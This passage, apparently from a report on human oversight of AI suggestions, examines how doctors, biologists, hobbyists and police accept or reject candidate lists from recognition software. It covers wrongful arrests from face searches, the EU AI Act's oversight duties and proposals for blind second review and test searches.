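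Groh and colleagues also reversed the order of the three buttons for some doctors. Moving "keep" from the bottom to the top did not change how often doctors ignored a suggestion, which fits Baker and Bindemann's finding that the wording of a refusal made no difference. But with "put first" at the bottom, doctors used it 9 points less often and added the suggestion lower on their list instead. This made their first diagnoses less accurate, by 12 points for dermatologists and 7 points for primary-care doctors. A design meant to make rejection easier may therefore change how people accept suggestions without leading them to reject more.

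The 47%-accurate software was about equally good on light and dark skin, but its suggestions widened the gap between primary-care doctors' accuracy on light skin and on dark skin by five percentage points. The gap did not clearly widen among dermatologists. Groh and colleagues suggest that primary-care doctors knew less about which diseases they could rule out on dark skin. If so, advice that is equally accurate for all patients can still help some of them less, because the person checking it is less able to judge it in their cases.

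### Species names and new animals

iNaturalist, a website and app for sharing photographs of wild plants and animals, gives users several ways to disagree with its suggestions. Its software considers both the photograph and the place. Suppose a picture looks twice as much like beetle A as beetle B, but B is ten times as common in the area. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, B is five times as likely to be right. The same reasoning can push a correct answer down the list when a species has just reached a new region, so users can also look at suggestions that the site does not expect nearby.

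When no species stands out, the software can suggest a broader group. If three species in one genus have probabilities of 35%, 30% and 25%, the genus has a probability of 90%, even though the most likely species is probably wrong. The user can accept the genus, choose a species or type another name. A police officer trying to identify a person has no equivalent option, because no broader group would be a useful answer.

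Other users can then agree or propose a different name, and the site adopts an identification once more than two-thirds of them support it. None of the studies described here measured how often people take the first suggestion or how often the community later corrects it.

The correction rate may understate the error rate, because later users see the first name and may agree with it. If 150 of every 1,000 accepted first suggestions are wrong and the community corrects 90 of them, the correction rate will be 9% while the true error rate is 15%. A better study would log the whole list and the rank of the chosen name, then ask specialists to identify a random sample of the photographs without seeing any earlier answer.

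Biologists' work is closer to a police search when they look through a catalogue for an individual animal, such as a whale with distinctive tail markings or a zebra with a particular stripe pattern. But when they decide that "none is correct", they add the animal to the catalogue as a new individual.

Both kinds of mistake distort estimates of the population. In the simplest method, biologists identify *n*₁ animals in one survey and *n*₂ in a second, and count the *m* animals that appear in both. They then estimate

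population = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

With 100 animals in each survey and 20 in both, the population estimate is 500. If reviewers wrongly reject 5 of the 20 true matches, *m* falls to 15 and the estimate rises to 667. If they find all 20 but wrongly match 8 new animals to old ones, *m* rises to 28 and the estimate falls to 357. With both mistakes, the estimate is 435, which looks reasonable even though the catalogue contains 13 errors.

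The experiments described here did not include animal catalogues, so they do not show how often either mistake occurs. Biologists have evidence that would help to measure this. Two sightings on the same day at opposite ends of an ocean cannot be the same whale, and genetic samples can confirm whether two photographs show the same animal.

### Soldiers' portraits and their records

Civil War Photo Sleuth is a free website for identifying people in portraits from the American Civil War. A user uploads a portrait and tags clues such as coat colour or the number of bars on a shoulder strap. The site uses these tags to filter military records, and face recognition then ranks the remaining portraits. The site keeps every candidate above a fixed similarity score, so a list may contain three faces or more than 900. When the user opens a candidate beside the uploaded portrait, the site hides the score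 to avoid influencing the comparison.

*Photo Sleuth* (Mohanty, Thames and colleagues, 2020) reports that users matched 119 unidentified portraits to 88 soldiers in the month after the site opened in August 2018. When the researchers reconstructed the searches, the chosen soldier ranked in the top 50 but not first for 19 portraits, and outside the top 50 for another 11, which implies that he ranked first for the other 89. Users therefore chose someone other than the first candidate in about a quarter of matches.

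Users also uploaded 602 portraits that remained unidentified, about five for every one they matched. Some of these users may never have examined their candidate lists properly, so the figure does not measure how often users rejected every candidate. Still, many users evidently accepted leaving a portrait unidentified. That was often the right outcome, because the site began with only about 15,000 identified portraits, while some 4 million portraits from the period survive.

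A historian of Civil War photography, who was also one of the paper's authors, checked the matches. Some portraits had a name written on them, and some were copies of a portrait already in the gallery. Either clue made the task much easier:

| Evidence besides facial likeness | Soldiers identified | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written name and identical copy | 17 | 0 |
| Identical copy only | 13 | 0 |
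| Written name only | 21 | 1 |
| Neither | 37 | 12 |

Overall, 15% of the identifications were wrong, but the rate was 32% when users had neither a name nor a copy. These users could still consult military records, so having other information did not prevent the errors. Some of the historian's verdicts were also uncertain, such as "probably not" and "possibly yes". The check covered only accepted matches, so it did not measure how often users rejected the right soldier.

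Outside knowledge can lead a user to doubt a correct candidate. David Morin, a collector, searched for an unknown officer whose portrait came from a photographer in New Hampshire. The first of five candidates was William H. Baldwin. Morin saw the likeness but was sceptical because Baldwin had served in a New York regiment. Further research showed that Baldwin had grown up in New Hampshire, and another copy of the portrait later turned up with his name on it. If Morin had filtered the search by New Hampshire regiments, Baldwin would not have been on the list.

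Mohanty, Abdol-Hamid and colleagues (2019), in *Second Opinion*, tested experts and untrained people on shorter lists. Ten experts, with an average of 15 years' experience, each compared a probe with five candidates. One candidate was right, but the researchers told the experts there might be anywhere from zero to five matches. All ten found the right soldier, and their reported precision implies that together they wrongly picked only two of the 40 wrong candidates. The pictures showed only heads, so the experts could not have relied on uniforms.

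The researchers also paid 300 online workers to compare one candidate each with a probe. Of the 240 who saw a wrong candidate, 138 called it a match, 91 rejected it and 11 were undecided. Of the 60 who saw the right one, 52 accepted it. Only 27% of the workers' matches were therefore correct. (The paper gives 37.68%, which is the number of correct matches divided by the number of wrong ones, instead of by all matches.)

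Combining six workers' ratings for each candidate worked better, provided that a "different" rating counted four times as much as a "same" rating. This rule rejected 30 of the 40 wrong candidates and kept all ten right ones. An ordinary average rejected only 11. But the researchers chose the weights after seeing the results, and every list contained the right soldier, so the rule needs to be tested on new lists, including some without a match.

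None of the experts changed their answers after seeing the workers' opinions, so both false picks remained. Yet their average rating of the task's ease rose from 3.7 to 4.5 out of 5, and several said they felt more confident. *SleuthTalk* (2026), which describes a private discussion space added to the same website, also reports that users became more confident in their identifications. They valued seeing other people's reasoning and being able to change their minds without embarrassment. Those are good reasons to offer such a space, but the earlier study shows that people can gain confidence without correcting a mistake.

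Users also have trouble judging the software itself. In *What Lies Beneath*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) asked 252 people to do eight searches each, with an older or newer face recognition model chosen at random. The older model returned an average of 378 candidates and the newer one 20, with the right soldiers ranked higher. When asked whether the model had changed since the previous search, people were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance, although they rated the newer model as more accurate on average.

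Participants also made only about five side-by-side comparisons per search on average, and the researchers required at least three. On a list of 378, they therefore gave nearly every face at most a glance at its thumbnail. A user who rejects such a list has decided only that none of the few candidates they opened is correct.

### Searching beyond a list of labels

Two experiments with text recorded how often people looked beyond a short list. They are only an analogy for image recognition, because people can check a label against the meaning of the words, whereas nothing in a face gives the person's name. The experiments still show what people do when looking further is easy and they have some idea what to look for.

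Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, asked 54 online workers to label customers' questions to a phone company, using 21 possible labels. One group saw all the labels in alphabetical order, and two groups saw the software's top five, with a button that revealed the rest.

| | Weaker software | Stronger software |
|---|---|---|
| First label right | 44% | 59% |
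| Right label missing from the top five | 14% | 6% |
| People opened the full list | 29% | 17% |
| People followed a wrong first label | 11% | 26% |
| People's final accuracy | 79% | 78% |

People without suggestions were right 72% of the time. Those with suggestions opened the full list two to three times as often as they needed to, so they did not treat the top five as the only possible answers. They also did much better than the software's first choice. But the stronger software did not improve their accuracy further, because they followed more than twice as large a share of its mistakes.

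Desmond and colleagues suggest that the weaker software made people suspicious by being confidently wrong. Alternatively, the stronger software may have answered the easy questions correctly, leaving mistakes that were also hard for people to spot. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but either would limit how much a better classifier improves the final answers.

In the second experiment, reported in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) recruited 18 medical students and graduates to label terms in doctors' notes, using a vocabulary of more than 400,000 labels. Some participants had only a search box, while others also saw ten suggestions. For one group, the researchers secretly removed the right label from some of the suggestion lists that would normally have included it.

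| Right label | How often people searched |
|---|---|
| Among the ten suggestions | 17% |
| Missing because the software had failed to find it | 82–85% |
| Missing because the researchers had removed it | 73% |

The participants were good at noticing that a label was missing, probably because they often knew which word they wanted. A clinician who reads "carbo" in a note about chemotherapy can look for "carboplatin" whether or not it is on the list. But participants searched less when they expected the software to suggest the right label. They found and correctly labelled 53% of the terms whose labels the researchers had removed from the list, compared with 76% for people who had no suggestions. Some settled for a related label, such as "ultrasonography" for an echocardiogram. Others rightly rejected the list but wrongly concluded that no label existed, which is a mistaken "none is correct"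 answer.

In a second stage, the software marked some terms and filled in their labels before the clinicians began. The clinicians still corrected wrong labels, but they were slower to challenge terms that the software should not have marked, and they added fewer terms of their own. In surveys afterwards, they said they had been thorough. They had checked the software's suggestions but did not notice that they were looking less carefully for terms it had missed.

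## Police searches, wrongful arrests and legal duties

If a police officer picks the wrong face from a candidate list, an innocent person may spend months in jail before anyone looks at the list again, whereas the next doctor who reads a patient's notes can correct a wrong label.

### How US police use candidate lists

American police often get much longer lists than the fifty faces SARI returns. In a 2019 affidavit published by the NACDL, an association of US defence lawyers, the researcher Clare Garvie wrote that a list may contain a few hundred people. The New York Police Department (NYPD) system returned 200 or more. Each agency decides how many candidates to show and whether to show their scores. Garvie also cites one department's documents, which show that police investigated and charged a person who had ranked 319th. That pick may have been right, but police have many chances to make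 a false pick from a list that long.

Police policies commonly describe the reviewer's pick as only a lead. Under the NYPD's policy, a match is "solely an investigative lead and not probable cause for arrest", according to *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. Probable cause is the reasonable ground for suspicion that US police need for an arrest. The FBI similarly requires an officer trained in comparing faces to review the candidates from searches of its own photograph database, and it bars agencies from acting on the result alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology*.

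This rule limits what police may do with a pick, but it doesn't make the pick more accurate and could make it less accurate. Reviewers have less reason to reject a doubtful face if they expect an investigator to check the lead, and investigators have less reason to check it if they assume a trained reviewer has already compared the faces. Researchers could test the effect on reviewers by telling some participants that their answer will start an inquiry and others that it will lead to an arrest.

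Many reviewers have had little training. In *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that all seven federal law enforcement agencies it examined began using face recognition services without requiring any training, and only two required it by April 2023. Agencies with available data had run about 60,000 searches. Only 10 of the FBI's 196 users (5%) had completed formal training, according to Biometric Update's *US oversight body demands biometrics privacy training upgrades at DHS FBI*. The agencies accepted all ten of GAO's recommendations, so training may have improved since.

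Supervisors don't always check the picks either. In 2025 the NYPD's Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 face recognition analyses, about a third of them without a supervisor's review, according to CaraComp's summary of news coverage of a city watchdog's inquiry. Investigators had also reportedly broken department policy by searching with photographs of celebrities in place of the person they wanted. Review can't fix such a search because the software returns people who resemble the celebrity, so even a candidate who matches the photograph perfectly is probably the wrong person.

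### How many wrongful arrests are known

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented US wrongful arrests as of March 2026, mostly of Black people. A month later, Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), named 14 people. By July, the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), a court filing for one of those 14, put the total at 15.

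Most of the six-case difference comes from how the organizations counted, rather than from new wrongful arrests in those four months. Only two of the 15 cases, those of Kimberlee Williams and Jalil Richardson, seem to have become public after March.

The total has since reached at least 16. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio, who is on neither ACLU list, sue the detective who had him arrested for cheque fraud. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes the arrest in Jacksonville of a man identified only as "Nick", who may be a seventeenth case.

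These figures are certainly too low, because cases take years to surface. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, but the public only learned of it in April 2026. The known cases may also be untypical. Cole (2005), in *More Than Zero*, catalogued 22 fingerprint misidentifications and argued that the special circumstances of such cases are more likely to explain why people discovered the error than why it happened. The same is probably true of facial misidentifications. Four of the 14 people on the ACLU's April list lived far from the crime, which gave them unusually strong alibis that someone who lived nearby and was home alone would not have.

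No one can turn the count into an error rate either. Miami police ran 2,500 face searches between 2020 and 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions, according to the AI Incident Database's summary of a *Washington Post* investigation. Fewer than 7% of the defendants learned that police had used the technology, and the rest had no way to show that a search had gone wrong.

### Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint

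In March 2004, bombs in Madrid killed 191 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and emailed it to other police agencies. The FBI's database search returned 20 candidates, and the fourth was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, according to the US Justice Department Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). Mayfield's prints were on file from his military service and a 1984 arrest.

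FBI examiner Terry Green was the first person who could have rejected Mayfield. He instead declared a match, which the government's affidavit called a "100% identification". Spain later named Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian living in Spain, as the source of the print, so the FBI's candidate list almost certainly did not include the right person. Green passed over three higher-ranked candidates, so simple deference to the top one cannot explain the mistake. The Inspector General blamed an unusually close resemblance between the two prints, and found that examiners had begun to see features in the blurred print because they had already seen them in Mayfield's.

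Two other FBI specialists, the head of the unit and a retired examiner with over thirty years' experience, then checked the match. Both confirmed it, knowing that a colleague had already made the identification. Kenneth Moses, an independent examiner appointed by the court, called the comparison "quite difficult" but reached the same conclusion. The four experts' agreement was much weaker evidence than four independent searches of the list would have been, because three of them had started from the print the first had chosen.

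The Spanish police made their own comparison and correctly rejected Mayfield as a match. They told the FBI in April, but the FBI stood by its identification and arrested him weeks later, in May. It held him for two weeks and withdrew the identification after Spain named Daoud. The Inspector General criticized the FBI for not properly reconsidering the match when it received the Spanish result.

### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

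In November 2023 a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. The following August, police arrested Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away and says he had never visited the town. The table is based on Dillon's lawsuit, which gives one side of the case. The two local agencies told ABC News that they could not comment.

| Stage | Who could have rejected Dillon | What happened, according to the lawsuit |
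|---|---|---|
| Face search | A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office | Searched with a dim, angled photograph of a computer screen, then sent the investigator Dillon's name and "93% match", without the other candidates or their scores |
| Telephone call the same day | The investigator, from the Jacksonville Beach police | Heard Dillon deny everything and describe a scar from hairline to nose, replied "I'm convinced it's you", and left the call out of the file |
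| Photo line-up | The restaurant's manager | Picked Dillon from six photographs and was "100%" sure |
| Number-plate search | The investigator | Learned that cameras in the county had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles, and did not tell the judge |
| Arrest warrant | A judge | Signed it without knowing about the scar, the distance, the number plates or the manager's description of the culprit as a regular customer |

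Only the sergeant is known to have had access to the candidate list. Everyone after the sergeant received one name instead of the list and had to decide whether that name was right, so a "none is correct" button on the sergeant's screen could not have helped them. The investigator and the judge also saw the likeness score, described as a "93% match".

The investigator had better grounds for rejecting Dillon than any face reviewer could have had. Dillon lived 300 miles away, so he was unlikely to be a regular customer, and the investigator could have checked the scar against the footage. But the investigator had already declared the case solved. The local policy described results as "strictly investigative leads" but, according to the lawsuit, did not specify what an officer had to check before asking for a warrant.

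Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks of the arrest. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs Florida's shared face recognition system, said that results "are never 'matches'" and that liability rests solely with any officer who treats one as grounds for arrest, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026). That may be legally correct, but as an account of how the mistake happened, it omits the sergeant's email, which called the result a match. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who spent about six months in jail, alleges that police in Fargo, North Dakota, also treated a search result as probable cause, according to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026).

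### How a software pick becomes a witness's pick

The face search may have influenced the manager's choice of Dillon. The software had selected him because he resembled the man in the footage, and the police then put his photograph among those of five people chosen to resemble Dillon. He was therefore probably the one who looked most like the culprit, and a witness with a good memory of the culprit might pick him for that reason. The manager's choice still looked like separate evidence against him, and the warrant application pointed out that she had chosen the same man as the face search.

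A rough calculation shows how much weaker a witness's pick is as evidence when software has found a suspect who looks like the culprit. In the line-up experiments where witnesses had a warning, they picked the culprit 54% of the time and an innocent suspect 19% of the time. If a suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent before the line-up, a pick raises the chance of guilt from 50% to 54 ÷ (54 + 19), or 74%. If an innocent look-alike found by software attracts 45% of witnesses, a pick raises it only to 54 ÷ (54 + 45), or about 55%, so the witness adds almost nothing, however confident she feels. More than half of the 15 arrests in the ACLU's count involved a line-up of this kind.

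Police can also receive a suspect's name without learning that it came from a face search. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator emailed a security picture to a mailing list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a face search and sent back her name. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that face recognition software had identified her. Police in two other counties heard only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case. Detectives compared the photographs, saw a likeness and obtained warrants. Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, but she spent six months in jail, as Yu and Wessler report.

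Detroit and Indiana now forbid arrests based only on a face search followed by a line-up. The judge in Osorio's case ruled that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). That principle doesn't specify what counts as corroboration, and the Detroit rule is clearer. Useful corroboration has to come from evidence other than appearance. The man in the McDonald's had apparently ordered through an app or website, so the restaurant's records might have named him, but Dillon's lawyers believe the police never asked for them.

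### Face searches on immigration officers' phones

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by face recognition and determine their immigration status. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a wrong match could lead to the detention or deportation of American citizens. In October 2025 the news site 404 Media quoted Bennie Thompson, a member of Congress, as saying that ICE officials regard an apparent match as "definitive", and that an officer may ignore a birth certificate that contradicts it. In January 2026 the same site reported testimony that the app had given two different wrong names for one detained woman.

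If Thompson's account is accurate, ICE has reversed the rule that a match is only a lead, since the app's answer would outrank other evidence. Yet an officer on the street has an advantage over a detective with a blurred still, because the person is present and can answer questions, show documents or pose for another photograph. If two scans of the same person produce different names, at least one name must be wrong, and the officer can recognize this without any skill in comparing faces. An officer who has to treat the app as definitive can't act on that discrepancy.

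### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has made human oversight a legal duty. Article 14 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that identify people at a distance by comparing them with a database. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

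- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system safely

An additional rule for remote biometric identification, which includes police face searches, forbids anyone to act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule excludes systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as passport gates. It also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so a country can exempt the searches most likely to put someone in jail. Even then, Article 26 bars police from making a decision that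 harms someone legally on the basis of such a search alone. This restriction resembles the American "lead only" policies but has the force of law.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply to biometric identification from December 2, 2027, and to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates from August 2, 2028. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply, which could matter for SARI, in use since 2018.

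### Would a "none is correct" button be enough?

A "none is correct" button lets a reviewer disregard the software's candidates, so it helps meet one of the duties in Article 14. It does not explain what a likeness score means or provide a second person to confirm the match.

An option to reject every candidate is not enough unless the rejection has some authority outside the office that makes it. When the NYPD searched for a man in a public-lewdness case in 2025, its face recognition unit reported no match. Hours later, another unit supplied a "possible match" that led to the arrest of Trevis Williams, according to the Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025). Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall and says the police were looking for a man of 5 feet 6, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. The first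 unit had correctly answered "none", but its answer did not bind anyone else. A police force could, for example, require anyone who wants to pursue a face after another unit has rejected the search to explain in writing what has changed.

A developer could also easily claim to meet the duty to keep people aware of automation bias by putting a warning on the screen. But the students in Fysh and Bindemann's study often followed wrong labels even after a warning, so regulators would learn more by asking developers and police forces for evidence that their reviewers reject wrong candidates.

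Developers could also argue that software that only ranks faces never makes an "identification", so the two-person rule does not apply to it. This argument looks weak because the Act defines these systems by their purpose of establishing who somebody is. The rules are not in force, and no court has yet decided the question.

### A second reviewer who does not know the first answer

The Act requires two people to verify a match "separately", but it does not say that the second must be unaware of the first one's answer. The way the second review is done could make a large difference. Suppose a first reviewer picks a stranger from 30 of every 100 lists that do not include the person sought. If a second reviewer sees only the chosen face, knows that a colleague chose it, and agrees 80% of the time, 24 innocent people become suspects. If the second reviewer instead sees the whole list without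 knowing the first answer, and picks the same stranger 15% of the time, the number falls to between four and five.

The real benefit would probably be smaller, because both reviewers can mistake the same lookalike for the person in the probe image. Blind review also loses some correct picks. If each reviewer independently finds the right person on 70% of the lists that include that person, both do so on only 49%.

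A police force could limit this loss by letting one pick start an inquiry but requiring two independent picks before it shows anyone's photograph to a witness. Detectives could still look for payment records or an alibi after the first pick. They would have to wait only to show the photograph, because a witness who sees the software's mistaken match may then seem to remember that person. The force should also record any disagreement between the picks and give that record to the defence.

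By this standard, the NYPD's problem includes the analyses that supervisors did review, as well as the third that they didn't. A supervisor who sees the analyst's pick before signing off on it is in much the same position as the FBI specialists who confirmed Mayfield's print.

### Test cases and records of rejections

Blind review can prevent mistakes, but it doesn't show how many remain. To find out, a police force could insert test searches into its ordinary work, using pictures of volunteers who are not in the gallery, so any pick would be a mistake. With 26,000 searches a year, one test in every hundred would give about 260 results, enough to measure a false-pick rate of 20% to within about five percentage points. The force would also need to insert known matches, as White and colleagues proposed, to measure how often reviewers miss the right person.

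The test pictures should be as dark and blurred as those in real searches, and the organizers have to intercept each reviewer's pick before a detective acts on it. The tests can be run without reviewers knowing which searches are tests, as Dror and Wertheim's fingerprint experiments showed. Organizers can test second reviewers the same way, by sending them a face known to be wrong and seeing whether the reviewers confirm it.

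Records would show what happens in real searches. A useful record would contain the probe, the full candidate list with its order and scores, the faces the reviewer opened, the final answer and the reason for any rejection. It would also include the second reviewer's answer and what investigators later found. With such a record, Dillon's lawyers could have seen how many other people the software had suggested and how close their scores were.

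For remote biometric identification, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires logs of when someone used the system, which database it searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. It does not expressly require a record of the candidate lists that reviewers rejected, so a police force could comply without knowing how often its officers answer "none".

No police or immigration agency appears to publish how often its reviewers reject every candidate. Detroit comes closest: its police ran nine face searches in 2025, and only one produced a lead, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Reviewers may have rejected the candidates in the other eight, but the total doesn't distinguish those rejections from searches that failed because of a poor picture. In New York, council member Tiffany Cabán complained in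 February 2025 that the NYPD had not updated its public face recognition figures since 2019, as recorded in citymeetings.nyc's *Clarification on facial recognition website and discussion of protocol breaches* (2025).

Like an override rate, a published rejection rate would need test results beside it to show whether the rejections were right.
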